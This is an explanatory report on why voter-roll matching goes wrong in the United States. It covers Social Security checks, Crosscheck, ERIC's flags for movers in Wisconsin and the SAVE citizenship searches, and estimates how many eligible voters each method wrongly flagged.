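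Suppose that the 50,000 people on both example lists are genuine applicants, and that the state requires an exact match on first name, surname and birth date. Only 41,470 would pass, and the state would falsely flag the other 8,530, or 17%. If five fictitious applicants also applied and matched nobody, the state would flag about 1,700 genuine applicants for each fictitious one.

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires states to compare new registrations with driver's license or Social Security records. Speaking for the Brennan Center, a think tank and advocacy group, Goldberg (2007) argued in *Testimony of Deborah Goldberg Before the U.S. House Subcommittee on Elections* that Congress meant the comparison to help voters. It would keep the state from giving one voter another's identifying number, and a match would spare some people who registered by mail from showing documents. But a minority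 of states refused to register anyone who failed to match, a policy critics called "no match, no vote". A federal court blocked Washington State's version in August 2006, and most of the other states then changed their policies. Florida kept its rule, and the Brennan Center and two other groups sued in 2007 to stop it.

Georgia's "exact match" policy came from the same law. In *Fair Fight Action, Inc. v. Raffensperger* (2021), the federal district court noted that the Act requires matching but doesn't say what should happen to applicants who fail it, and that Georgia had added the consequences. According to Democracy Docket's *Georgia Judge Upholds Voting Practices Challenged by Fair Fight and Others*, the plaintiffs said the policy put a heavier burden on voters of color and naturalized citizens, whose records were more likely to contain mismatches. The judge agreed that several factors,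 including Georgia's history of discrimination, supported their claim. He still rejected it in 2022 because he thought those factors described minority life in Georgia generally and didn't show that the policy gave minority voters fewer opportunities. By then Georgia had relaxed the policy. Fair Fight Action's *Fighting Back for Voters* credits the lawsuit with getting Georgia to stop keeping eligible people off the active voter list when their details didn't match license records character for character.

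Voter records often fail the Social Security check. Goldberg told Congress that SSA had admitted in early 2007 that 46.2% of the voter records it received didn't match its own. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Accuracy of the Help America Vote Verification Program Responses* (2009) found that 2.4 million of 7.7 million requests, or 31%, failed in fiscal year 2008. Three other SSA programs, which check details for employers and licensing agencies, had failure rates between 6% and 15%.

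Those other programs can safely allow small differences in the name and birth date because they use the full Social Security number. The voter check has only four digits, so everything else must match exactly. It rejects "Mary Simth" for Mary Smith, "Greg" for Gregory, and "Mary Jones-Smith" if SSA has her as Mary Smith.

However, the auditors attributed only about 83,000 failures to name errors and 65,000 to compound names, together at most 6% of the total. Some of the remaining applicants may have given false details, but the auditors couldn't establish how many. SSA had never tested the accuracy of its answers and had no way to run sample data through the system.

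The auditors traced one cause to 1972, when SSA moved its records from computer cards to tape and marked about 4 million that had problems, such as a mismatch between two of its files. The designers of the voter check later made it answer "no match" for any marked record. During a database change in 2007, SSA left out the marks by mistake, and some people with marked records began to match. They failed again after SSA restored the marks. At least 356 applicants got both a "match" and a "no match" for identical details.

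The overall failure rate in 2025 was 14%, much lower than in 2008, but the two years are hard to compare because states probably send very different kinds of records. The 2025 rate was 2.5% in Missouri, 47% in Georgia and 97% in Maryland, and typing errors can't explain differences that large. Missouri made 1.6 million requests, far more than its new voters could account for, so it was probably checking people already on its roll. Without Missouri and Pennsylvania, the two heaviest users, the failure rate was 24%.

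### Scored and learned matching

Newer software can recognize many of these variations. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026), an audit of how SSA matches outside reports to its master file, tested three techniques that other federal agencies already use. Edit distance counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into another. Phonetic matching compares how names sound, and token matching compares the separate words in a name, regardless of order. The software combines these comparisons into a confidence score, and the agency chooses a cutoff.

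Developers train a learned matcher on pairs of records that people have labeled as the same person or different people. A language model can compare the records as text, and may recognize "Bill" as short for "William" without a list of nicknames. These methods can find true pairs that an exact rule misses, but they can't separate two Daniel Kims whose records agree in every field. At best they can give such a pair a lower score because the name is common.

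SSA's auditors tested the scoring techniques on 30 reports of deaths, wages and imprisonment that the agency's systems had failed to match. The techniques matched 25 of them with at least 90% confidence, but the rules that SSA employees already use to match records by hand would have matched 26. Much of the gain could therefore come from ordinary fixes. For example, a defect stopped one system from matching any surname of exactly seven letters, such as Johnson or Ramirez. SSA staff had known of it since at least 2015 and had not fixed it ten years later.

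The auditors had also picked the 30 reports by judgment, not at random, so the success rate is weak evidence about unmatched reports in general. In a larger test, SSA ran 300 unmatched wage reports through one of its own improved programs, which matched only 7 with at least 90% confidence. It matched 4 of the 10 reports that the auditors had picked by hand and 3 of the other 290, or about 1%. With 52 million unmatched wage reports over five years, even 1% would be about half a million more matches, but most reports would remain unmatched.

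The audit also counted only the matches that SSA had missed. It didn't test how often looser rules would join two different people's records. In one case, SSA overpaid about $83,000 because it missed a death report in which a state had reversed the person's first and last names. But a false match could attach a death report to a living person and cut off their benefits. SSA had no record of weighing these risks against each other, and the auditors recommended that it do so before changing its rules.

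A confidence score can also be misleading. In the reversed-name case, the software gave "Doe Jane" and "Jane Doe" a score of 100%. The score measures how similar the names are, so two unrelated women named Jane Doe would get the same score. The match was convincing because SSA also had a full Social Security number and a birth date to compare. A voter-roll search with fewer fields could produce the same 100% from much weaker evidence.

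Scores are well calibrated if pairs that score 90% are the same person 90% of the time. A model can lose this property when an agency moves it from its training data to a real search. If the software compares only people with the same birth date, the example lists contain about 48,500 true pairs and 45.6 million false ones. Suppose developers trained a model on equal numbers of true and false pairs, and its 99% scores were right 99% of the time on similar test data. In the real search, only about 10% of the pairs with that score would be true, because false pairs are about 940 times as common as true ones. The developers could correct the scores if they knew how many true pairs to expect, but officials searching for rare cases usually don't know this. Goel and colleagues cite earlier tests in which a statistical matcher made more errors when the share of people on both lists fell from 50%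 to 20%. In their own search for double voters, the share was below 1%.

Looser matching can also create new errors for people with certain names. Chang and Zhang differ by one letter in five. They can be two spellings of the same Chinese surname or the names of unrelated people, and the number of differing letters doesn't show which. A matcher trained mostly on English names may also mishandle compound surnames and names that put the family name first. To find out whether its matcher makes more errors for some groups of names, an agency would have to measure false matches and missed matches separately for each group.

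Florida used a crude form of similarity matching in 2000. Goldberg told Congress that the state removed thousands of legal voters because their names shared 80% of their letters with names on a list of people with felony convictions. Under that rule, a John Michaels could lose his registration because of a John Michaelson. In 2004 Florida produced another list of 47,000 suspected felons, and only 61 of them had Hispanic surnames. Florida had so many Hispanic residents that this can't have been chance, so something in the process must have been leaving them out. The list also included too many Black voters and thousands of people whose voting rights the state had already restored.

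## Duplicate and moved registrations: what audits of voter matching found

The errors in Florida's lists came from linking voters to other people. Even when an election office links the right records, it can cancel a registration the voter still needs if it misjudges which of two registrations or addresses is current. Researchers have used records from Iowa and Wisconsin to measure how often this could happen. The Iowa records come from the Interstate Crosscheck Program, which looked for people registered in more than one state, and the Wisconsin records come from a search for voters who had moved.

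### What Crosscheck sent to the states

Kansas's secretary of state ran Crosscheck, which started in 2005 with four states and had 28 by 2014. Every January, each state uploaded its voter roll. The software then looked for registrations in different states with the same first name, last name and date of birth. (An early version also required the same middle name, according to MIT Election Lab's *interstate voter registration data matching*.)

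Each state got back a list of its own voters who matched someone elsewhere. The list also gave middle names, suffixes such as "Jr." and the last four Social Security digits, but the software didn't use them to reject a match, as Advancement Project's *Questions & Answers* (2015) explains. So two people with different Social Security numbers would still appear as a pair.

In 2012, Crosscheck compared more than 45 million registrations from 15 states and reported 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters". Goel and colleagues reproduce a grid of the results in a 2017 draft of their study of double voting. The grid shows that Crosscheck added up the states' lists, so it counted each of the 697,537 pairs twice, once for each state.

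States didn't have to act on their lists. The program's 2014 guide advised that a state could cancel the registration with the earlier date in a pair if the Social Security digits matched and the middle names were consistent. The guide also warned that many apparent double votes were false positives, caused by voters signing the wrong line or clerks confusing a father with his son.

### How many people voted twice in 2012

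Goel and colleagues studied how common double voting was in the 2012 presidential election, using a commercial file of 126 million vote records. They excluded records with first-of-the-month birthdays and records from seven states with unreliable birth dates, which left 104 million. Among these, they found 763,133 pairs with the same name and birth date.

They then estimated how many pairs would occur by chance, using the shared-birthday calculation adjusted for how common each name is. Subtracting those pairs left about 21,700 apparent double votes, so about 97% of the pairs were two different people.

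The figure of 21,700 double votes had to be scaled up to cover the whole country because the sample lacked 19.3% of all votes cast. A double vote could appear in the sample only if both of its records did, and the chance of that is 0.807², or about 0.65. Dividing 21,700 by 0.65 gives about 33,300 double votes among 129 million voters, or roughly one per 4,000 voters.

Even that estimate may be too high, because a clerical error can look like a double vote. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old registration, which was listed beside hers. About 1.6 million voters in the sample had an unused registration in another state. If clerks had wrongly marked 1.3% of those registrations as used, they would have created about 21,000 false double votes, nearly the whole estimate.

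Nobody knows the national error rate, so Goel and colleagues audited one city. In 47 random Philadelphia precincts, they compared the poll books from the 2010 election with the electronic voting records. About 1% of registrations with no vote in the poll book had an electronic record of voting. If that rate held nationwide, the estimate would fall to about 10,000 double votes, or one per 13,000 voters.

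Philadelphia may not be typical, and the audit couldn't detect mistakes in the poll books themselves, such as the one that affected Jeter. Its 1% figure may also be a little high. The 2017 draft reports that 67% of people whose records agreed that they had voted in 2010 had also voted in 2006, compared with 19% of those who hadn't voted in 2010. The rate was 45% among people with an electronic vote but no signature, so some of them had probably voted in 2010.

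### Canceling the registration in use

The national file had no Social Security numbers, so it couldn't show which pairs belonged to one person. The researchers asked every Crosscheck state for its list, and only Iowa could supply one showing whether the last four digits agreed. Both sets of digits were known for 34,900 of Iowa's 100,140 pairs in 2012:

| Registrations used to vote in 2012 | Digits match (one person) | Digits differ (two people) |
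|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier one | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later one, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

About three-quarters of these pairs were true duplicates, meaning that one person had two registrations. A duplicate registration is not evidence of two votes, because people rarely cancel their old registration when they move, and having two is harmless if they use only one. Of the nearly 26,000 people with true duplicates, 7 appeared to have voted twice.

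The table also supports the national method. When both registrations in a pair had a recorded vote, the digits matched about 0.5% of the time. Goel and colleagues' birthday model, which doesn't use Social Security numbers, had predicted 0.6% for the same states.

If the states had canceled the earlier registration in every true pair, they would have prevented 7 double votes and canceled 2,542 registrations that people used to cast their only vote, or 363 for each double vote prevented. The same calculation for 2014 gives 9 double votes and 2,018 registrations, or 224 for each. Goel and colleagues summarize this as about 300 legitimate votes impeded for each double vote prevented. They say "impeded" because some of these voters would have noticed the problem and fixed it before election day.

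All the harm in this calculation comes from correct matches. The digits show that two registrations belong to one person, but not which one the person still uses. The date is a poor guide because some states record when the voter first registered and others record the latest change. A voter might register in Iowa in 2012, move to Kansas in 2014 and return in 2016. If Iowa revives the old registration with its original date, the Kansas registration will look newer, and the date rule will cancel the Iowa registration the voter now uses. Among people with true duplicates who voted once, about one in five used the earlier registration.

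Skipping the Social Security check and canceling the earlier registration in all 34,900 pairs would have impeded even more votes. It would have impeded 5,696 votes to prevent the same 7 double votes, or about 800 for each double vote prevented. False matches made up a quarter of the pairs but would account for more than half of the impeded votes, partly because in many of them both people voted. Indiana wrote a similar cancellation rule into law, which led to a lawsuit. Officials couldn't have made the check for 65% of Iowa's pairs because at least one set of Social Security digits was missing.

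The 2017 draft gave the ratio as about 200 to one, and news stories and advocates may still use that figure. It came from a narrower set of pairs, because the draft left out states with poor data on birth dates and counted a pair as a likely duplicate only if the middle names were also consistent. In that set, 585 people had voted using only the earlier registration and 3 appeared to have voted twice, a ratio of 195 to one.

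Both ratios depend on very small numbers of double votes. With only 7 cases, chance alone could put the 2012 ratio anywhere from about 180 to 900. Iowa and its partner states may also have had unusually little double voting. Even if double voting had been ten times as common, the rule would still have impeded about 36 votes for each double vote prevented.

Seven apparent double votes is also fewer than Philadelphia's error rate would predict. About 12,000 people with true duplicates had voted at least once. If clerks had wrongly marked 1% of these people's other registrations as used, they would have created about 120 apparent double votes. Perhaps these states made fewer clerical errors, or some of the unused registrations had dropped out of the files that the researchers used.

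### How officials used the lists

Some people treated every Crosscheck match as possible fraud. After the program found 35,750 North Carolina vote records that matched votes in other states, a headline reported more than 35,000 incidents of "double voting". Goel and colleagues thought it unlikely, based on the Iowa data, that more than a handful were real double votes. Democracy North Carolina's *State Legislators Are Among "Duplicate Voters"* (2017) reported that four of the state's own legislators shared a name and birth date with a registration in another state.

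Virginia's election board told local officials in 2013 that its matches were "extremely accurate" and, wrongly, that the Social Security digits agreed in every case. It also told them that a match was legally enough to cancel a registration. The registrar in Chesterfield County held off on cancellations after finding a 17% error rate among active voters on the list, according to Advancement Project. In 2014, Ada County, Idaho, canceled every registration that Crosscheck had flagged and had to restore more than 750. One belonged to a school superintendent, who found out when she tried to vote for a school bond. New Hampshire first suggested that local officials could remove flagged voters without telling them, then backtracked, according to NHPR's *State Sends Mixed Signals to N.H. Towns on Rules for Removing Voters* (2017).

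Better identifying numbers might have prevented some of these mistakes, but Kentucky made mistakes even with full Social Security numbers on its roll. In 2006, it compared records with South Carolina and Tennessee, whose rolls also had them, and removed 8,105 voters who appeared to have registered more recently in one of those states. A month later, 259 of the removed voters turned up to vote in Kentucky's primary. MIT Election Lab describes this as a 10% error rate, but 259 is 3.2% of those removed. The true error rate could have been higher than 3.2%, since many people don't vote in primaries. A court ordered Kentucky to restore everyone it had removed.

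Crosscheck ended because of its poor security. Public records requests in 2017 revealed that it kept voter files on an insecure server and that officials emailed passwords. The names, birth dates and partial Social Security numbers of 945 voters became public. The program shut down in 2019 after a lawsuit and has been dormant since.

### Why states still need to look for movers

Without these searches, many outdated registrations would stay on the rolls. About 28.2 million people in the United States moved in 2022, Morse and colleagues report, but voters requested only 2.6% of the registration removals that states made between 2022 and 2024. In a 2008 survey, one voter in four wrongly believed that election officials or the post office would update their registration automatically. The best available estimate, which is dated, is that about 10% of voters are registered at an old address.

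Supporters of more cross-state matching therefore had a real problem to cite. A court filing in *Democratic Party of VA v. VA State Board of Elections* (2016) defends Virginia's use of Crosscheck by citing a 2005 commission on election reform, which called the procedures for voters who move between states "weak or nonexistent". The Public Interest Legal Foundation (2020), a conservative legal group, argues that removing duplicate and obsolete registrations makes voters more confident in elections and more likely to take part.

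A state could also use Crosscheck's lists without immediately removing the voters on them. Pennsylvania welcomed its list in 2014 but promised to remove voters only after they had confirmed living in another state or gone through the federal waiting period, according to PR Newswire's *Pennsylvania Enhances Voter List Accuracy with National Voter Registration Crosscheck Program* (2014). Under that policy, a falsely matched voter would usually receive a letter but stay registered.

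### What ERIC adds

The main alternative to Crosscheck is the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a nonprofit that seven states founded in 2012 with help from the Pew Charitable Trusts. Its members send it their voter rolls and motor vehicle records at least every 60 days. ERIC compares these records with one another and with federal death records and Postal Service change-of-address requests. It can match people by address, driver's license data and the last four Social Security digits as well as by name and birth date. States encode sensitive details such as birth dates before sending them, and ERIC encodes them again.

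The extra fields should prevent many of the coincidental matches that filled Crosscheck's lists. Motor vehicle records also reveal moves that voter rolls miss, because people usually update their license when they move. Since 2013, ERIC has found more than 28 million people whose registered address was older than the one on their license. Members must contact voters whose records ERIC identifies as outdated and write to eligible people who haven't registered.

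ERIC's membership fell from 33 states and the District of Columbia in 2022 to 24 states and the District by May 2025. Alabama, one of the states that left, has set up its own database and signed agreements to compare voter files with nine other states. Little is known about how the database matches records, so outsiders can't tell whether it has avoided Crosscheck's mistakes.

ERIC's accuracy is also hard to study, because its rules bar members from giving its data to researchers, but Wisconsin accidentally made it possible.

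### Wisconsin's second poll book

In October 2017, ERIC flagged 341,855 Wisconsin voters as possible movers. The state sent each a postcard, and 6,153 replied that they still lived at their registered address. The state removed the other 335,702 from the roll. It could do so immediately because Wisconsin is exempt from the National Voter Registration Act, which requires a two-election wait.

Some of the removed voters turned up at the February 2018 primary. The state election commission restored 12,133 registrations because it doubted the data used to remove them. For the next three elections it listed most of the remaining suspected movers in a separate poll book at each polling place. Voters listed there could sign the book to certify that they hadn't moved, then vote as usual.

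Poll books are public in Wisconsin, even though ERIC's lists are not. For *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) collected the movers' poll books from a random sample of places and looked up 60,145 of the people in them. They compared the state's voter files from before and after the elections to see who had voted and at which address. They estimated that about 4% of all the people in the books had voted in 2018 at the address ERIC had flagged as out of date.

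The 4% is a lower bound on the share of wrong flags, because the researchers could confirm that someone still lived at an address only if that person voted in 2018. Only about 41% of all registered voters on Wisconsin's roll voted in that year's elections under their existing registration number. If people who hadn't moved voted at the same rate, about 9% of those in the books were still at their old address. Huber and colleagues found a similar figure among suspected movers who voted somewhere in Wisconsin, about 9% of whom did so at the flagged address. They think this second figure is probably too high for everyone in the books, since people who moved are harder to trace.

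The books also left out voters the state had already cleared. Adding the 6,153 who returned the postcard and the 12,133 the commission restored brings the apparent false flags to about 28,000, or 8% of everyone ERIC flagged. Only about a fifth of these voters had returned the postcard.

Most of the flags were still correct because moving is common. The 28,000 apparent false flags are about 0.5% of Wisconsin's registered voters, more than ten times the highest possible false positive rate in the SAVE searches.

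### Why minority voters had more wrong flags

The errors were more common among minority voters than white voters. Wisconsin doesn't record voters' race, so Huber and colleagues estimated it from surnames and neighborhoods. About 6.5% of minority voters in the movers' books voted at the flagged address, compared with 2.7% of white voters. Differences in turnout don't explain this gap, because among suspected movers who voted, more than 21% of Black voters and 17% of Hispanic voters used the flagged address, compared with about 10% of white voters.

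Accounting for housing barely changed the racial gap in wrong flags. Huber and colleagues had expected apartment buildings and large households to explain part of it, since they make addresses harder to compare, but voters in those homes were slightly less likely to have been wrongly flagged. Comparing voters within the same municipality reduced the gap by about a third. The researchers suspect that frequent moves explain much of the rest, because someone who leaves an address and later returns can have several recent records that disagree, but they had no moving histories to test this. The Guardian's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters* found a similar pattern in a later list of suspected movers, with more wrong flags in nonwhite and low-income zip codes.

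Many of Wisconsin's errors came from mismatched addresses for the same person, rather than from confusing two people. Some voters had registered a car at a business, a vacation home or their child's college address. Others had a post office box on their license, or a street name spelled differently in the two files. Motor vehicle data helped ERIC find real movers, but it also introduced these errors. Huber and colleagues still support using ERIC, as long as officials treat a flag as evidence that a voter might have moved and not as proof.

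### Private tools for mass challenges

Private groups also search voter rolls to challenge registrations in bulk. EagleAI, a program promoted to conservative activists before the 2024 election, compares voter rolls with other records and helps users prepare challenges. Despite the name, the work it is known to automate is mostly looking up records and filling in forms. Election officials still decide whether to uphold a challenge.

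Anyone using such a tool has less information than ERIC, and often less than Crosscheck had, because public voter files lack Social Security digits and federal privacy law restricts access to driver's license records. The Postal Service's change-of-address list is easier to get, but Morse and colleagues point out that it has no birth dates and that one request can cover a whole household. It also includes people who are only away temporarily, such as a voter who forwards their mail to Florida for the winter. A volunteer could match that voter's name and address correctly and still challenge someone who is eligible to vote at home. The county then has to correct the mistake, and may have to ask the voter if it has no better record of where they live.

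## Citizenship checks: the right person with an out-of-date record

Flags for movers go wrong when officials can't tell which of two addresses is current. Citizenship flags can go wrong in a similar way, because a government file can still list someone as a noncitizen long after they naturalize. SAVE, the federal service many states now use for these checks, can search by Social Security number, so it should usually find the right person, but it may return a status that the person no longer has.

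### From benefits offices to voter rolls

The federal government created SAVE in 1987 to help agencies decide who was eligible for benefits such as unemployment insurance. Friedman and Orey (2026) explain in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* why election offices rarely used SAVE before 2025. An office had to pay for each search, enter one voter at a time and supply an immigration number issued by DHS, which few election offices have. SAVE also had no access to Social Security data, so it returned nothing about citizens born in the United States.

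These limits mattered much less in a benefits office. An immigrant applying for a benefit can give the caseworker their immigration number, and if SAVE returns the wrong status, they can dispute it with documents. Nearly everyone in a voter-roll search is a citizen, and most of them will never hear about it.

In March 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data. USCIS, the DHS agency that runs SAVE, had 30 days to rebuild the system, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. Over the rest of the year, it removed the old limits:

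| | Before 2025 | After the 2025 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Charge for each search | None |
| Voters per upload | One | Thousands |
| Number needed | DHS immigration number | Social Security number, later just the last four digits |
| Data searched | Immigration records | Immigration, Social Security and passport records |

USCIS (2025) announced the Social Security search in May. A USCIS official later said the agency had tested the new version and released it to users within two weeks. States had submitted more than 46 million voter searches by October 2025. Friedman and Orey report that a year later, 101 election offices in 29 states had signed up.

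### Why a correct link can give the wrong answer

Suppose a state searches for the Daniel Kim who was born in Seoul and became a citizen in 2022, uploading his name, birth date and full Social Security number. SAVE first checks the citizenship status in his Social Security record, according to emails that ProPublica and the Tribune obtained. Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they naturalize, and nobody has updated Kim's record, so it still lists him as a noncitizen.

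When the Social Security data suggests that a voter isn't a citizen, DHS searches other databases. One of them holds Kim's naturalization record, but SAVE may need his immigration number to find it. The state doesn't have that number, and DHS can't always locate it. A USCIS official told Missouri that some of the most accurate citizenship information was in DHS's own records, but that SAVE couldn't search it without that number. So DHS could naturalize someone and later flag them as a noncitizen because of another agency's old record.

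Passport data fills part of the gap, since people have to prove their citizenship to get a US passport. In October 2025, SAVE identified a voter as a noncitizen, but a later search identified the same voter as a citizen. When Missouri asked why, USCIS replied that DHS had gained access to passport data in between. The data doesn't help citizens who have never applied for a passport. If Kim hasn't left the country since he naturalized, he may not have one, and SAVE may keep flagging him.

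Many children become citizens without the ceremony and certificate that naturalized adults receive. Under current law, a permanent resident under 18 generally becomes a citizen automatically when a parent they live with naturalizes. The family doesn't have to file anything, so the child's immigration file and Social Security record may both stay unchanged. Anthony Nel, the Texas voter from South Africa, became a citizen through his parents at 16. To work out his status from its own files, DHS would have to link him to his parents and then check his age and where he was living on the day they naturalized.

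Other people were born abroad but are citizens from birth because they have an American parent. If they never got a passport or another official record of their citizenship, SAVE may have no better record to find. According to the Brennan Center, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights warned in 2018 that SAVE's data left out some of these citizens and some naturalized ones.

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, describes it as a tool that confirms citizenship where it can and leaves the rest to the states. By his account, a flag means only that USCIS couldn't confirm the voter's citizenship. That is much weaker than a finding that the voter is a noncitizen, but DHS's *Preventing Alien Voting*, a summary of its election work, calls the people SAVE flagged "non-citizens who illegally registered to vote".

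### National counts

The published totals come from different groups of states at different times:

| Period | Registrations searched | People flagged | Flags per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, seven states | 35 million | 4,200 | 120 |
| March 2026 | 49.5 million | 10,000 | 200 |
| Up to 22 June 2026, 25 states | 68 million | 28,000 | 410 |

ProPublica and the Tribune compiled the first row from states' announcements. The fact-checking article *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026) gives the figures in the second row, with registrations rounded to 49 million. Particle.news' *Federal Review Finds No Widespread Noncitizen Voting* gives the more exact 49.5 million and adds that the government referred the roughly 10,000 people to Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a criminal investigations agency within DHS. A citizen with an out-of-date record can therefore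 face a criminal inquiry as well as the loss of their registration. The last row comes from DHS's summary.

In the last row, SAVE flagged only about one registration in 2,400, but that was double the March rate. If the two totals count the same thing, the 18.5 million registrations added after March produced about 18,000 flags, or 970 per million, nearly five times the March rate. Some of the states that joined later may have more noncitizens on their rolls, or more naturalized citizens with old records. The totals also may not count the same thing, since the March figure covers referrals to investigators.

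DHS's total also includes people who weren't registered. The department counted 2,549 "noncitizen registrants" in Georgia, according to the State Election Board's *DHS Report*, which would be about 9% of the national total. But Groves (2026) reported in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most of these people had only applied to register and were still in "pending" status, according to the secretary of state's office. These applicants may well have been noncitizens, in which case Georgia's existing checks had already kept them off the roll.

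### Texas and Missouri

Texas had uploaded its entire voter roll to SAVE by September 2025. The next month it announced that SAVE had flagged 2,724 potential noncitizens among more than 18 million voters (Marfa Public Radio, 2025). That is about one voter in 6,600. The secretary of state's office sent the names to the counties without reviewing them, saying it isn't an investigative agency.

ProPublica and the Tribune then surveyed the 177 Texas counties with flagged voters. They got data from 97 that had either looked for proof of citizenship in state records or written to the voters. In these counties, more than 5% of the flagged people turned out to be citizens. The share was much higher in some small counties, such as Moore County, where six of 11 flagged people were citizens, and Duval County, where all three were.

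SAVE also found people who shouldn't have been on the roll. Several clerks found voters who had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election staff had registered them anyway. The best evidence against these voters was already in the county's own files. Other voters told clerks that they had misunderstood the eligibility questions when they got a driver's license.

The survey's 5% was a minimum because it counted only citizens counties had identified by early 2026. In May, Votebeat reported that the state had begun comparing the flags with driver's license records, which include proof of citizenship for some voters. The state then told counties that it was very important to reinstate voters who had already provided proof, according to The Texas Tribune. When Texas announced the results of the whole effort in September 2026, it acknowledged how error-prone the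 search had been, according to Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026).

Missouri first had SAVE check about 6,000 voters whom officials had some reason to think might not be citizens, rather than its whole roll. In early November 2025, USCIS told Missouri and four other states that some of the people it had identified as noncitizens were citizens, and sent corrected results. After the correction, SAVE's lists for just seven of the state's largest counties still had more than 1,200 names, at least a fifth of everyone Missouri had asked about.

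The state told county officials to temporarily bar the flagged voters from voting while it checked SAVE's findings. Clerks soon recognized neighbors, colleagues and people they had helped register at naturalization ceremonies on the lists. In Boone County, the second person listed was a man whom a member of the clerk's staff had registered at such a ceremony, and the staff member's initials were on his registration form. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

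In January 2026, Missouri sent counties shorter lists. Boone County's went from 74 names to 33, and St. Louis County's from 691 to 133. The state told the counties to restore everyone SAVE had flagged by mistake. One of them was Zuzana Kocsisova, a St. Louis voter from Slovakia who had been a citizen since 2019.

The shorter lists might still include citizens. Rebecca Rivas (2026) reported in *Missouri can keep using disputed federal voter database to review eligibility* that the state had written to about 1,000 flagged voters by late September. Patton (2026) reported in *Registered Boone County voters sent letters questioning their citizenship status* that two of the 33 people still listed in Boone County asked the clerk to take them off the roll. If only those two were noncitizens, 3% of the original 74 flags were correct; if all 33 were, 45% were correct.

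### The Bipartisan Policy Center's evaluation

Friedman and Orey studied how accurate SAVE was and how much work it created for election officials. They work at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, and had a research grant from the MIT Election Lab. Their evidence comes from election offices that had investigated SAVE's flags, so it tests SAVE's accuracy more directly than USCIS's own figure, which measures whether employees read the agency's files correctly.

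The center published its report in December 2026. In the four jurisdictions where the researchers had detailed data, several hundred of the people SAVE had flagged, or 22%, turned out to be citizens. The true share could be higher, because some citizens may never have answered a letter or found their documents.

News From The States correctly reported the 22% as a share of flagged people. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, wrote instead that SAVE had misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens. At that rate, SAVE would have wrongly flagged at least 12 million of the 60 million registrations in the count reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, but it flagged about 24,000 in total.

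If 22% of those 24,000 flags were wrong, SAVE wrongly flagged about 5,300 citizens, or one voter in 11,400. This estimate is rough because four jurisdictions may not be typical of the country and some searches used earlier versions of SAVE.

The report concludes that SAVE is useful as an initial screen but performs poorly as the only test of citizenship. Up to 78% of the flagged people may be noncitizens, so the list is worth checking, but a county that canceled every flagged registration would remove at least one citizen for every 3.5 noncitizens.

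The Fair Elections Center rejects even this limited use, arguing that SAVE isn't an appropriate tool for list maintenance, especially since other safeguards already keep nearly all noncitizens from voting. The disagreement is partly about how much the screen adds. Utah's citizenship audit, which used SAVE, found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens in more than 2 million records. Some people think finding them justifies a few hundred letters and phone calls, while others see the result as evidence that the existing safeguards work.

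### Earlier searches made the same mistake

States had used their own records to look for noncitizens long before the new version of SAVE. Lakin wrote in testimony to Congress that some of these efforts relied on "flawed data and dubious methodologies". The errors in Florida, Texas and Alabama were similar.

In 2012, Florida compared its voter roll with driver's license records and flagged about 180,000 people as potential noncitizens. Many of them had naturalized since getting a license. The state sent counties a list of about 2,600 names, and county officials soon found citizens on it. Florida then got access to SAVE, which it used to cut the list to fewer than 200. The state eventually removed 85 people from the roll. SAVE helped protect citizens here because Florida used it to look for evidence against another database's flags.

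Texas repeated the license search in 2019 and announced that it had found about 95,000 potential noncitizens, people who had shown a green card or similar document when they got a license, in some cases years earlier. Within days, the state had to drop about 25,000 people already known to be citizens. It abandoned the effort and settled the resulting lawsuits by agreeing to flag only people who had shown such a document after registering to vote, since they were probably noncitizens when they registered. People who showed the document first might have naturalized before registering.

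In August 2024, Alabama inactivated the voter registrations of 3,251 people who had at some point received an immigration number from DHS. At least 2,074 of them, or 64%, were eligible voters. A federal judge halted the program that October. An immigration number is especially poor evidence of noncitizenship because everyone who naturalizes has had one. Alabama was in effect searching for immigrants, and most immigrants who register to vote are citizens.

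### Why estimates of the error rate differ

The share of flags known to be wrong varies enormously among these searches:

| Search | Share of flagged people found to be citizens |
|---|---|
| Texas with SAVE, 97 counties, by early 2026 | more than 5% |
| Four jurisdictions with SAVE, Friedman and Orey | 22% |
| Boone County with SAVE | 55% (41 of 74) |
| Alabama, 2024, without SAVE | at least 64% (2,074 of 3,251) |
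| St. Louis County with SAVE | 81% (558 of 691) |

Local populations explain some of this. Suppose two counties each have 10 noncitizens on the roll, and SAVE flags all of them but also has an out-of-date record for one in every 100 naturalized voters. In a county with 500 naturalized voters, it will wrongly flag 5 people, and a third of its flags will be wrong. In a county with 5,000, it will wrongly flag 50 people, and 83% of its flags will be wrong. The share of wrong flags should be higher still in places where many people naturalized recently, because those voters have had less time to get a passport or update their Social Security record.

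Because Missouri checked only 6,000 pre-filtered suspects, its search should have had a higher base rate, and therefore better precision, than Texas's search of its whole roll. But the way officials choose suspects can undo this advantage. If they pick voters who once showed a green card, the group will include noncitizens but also many naturalized citizens, the people SAVE is most likely to get wrong.

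Missouri's high error rates may also reflect a better check of its flags. USCIS rechecked them after adding new data, which could clear many people at once. In Texas, the early figures depended on what each county had found in state records or heard from voters. A thorough check can make a search look worse than a careless check would, because flagged citizens are counted as errors only after someone identifies them.

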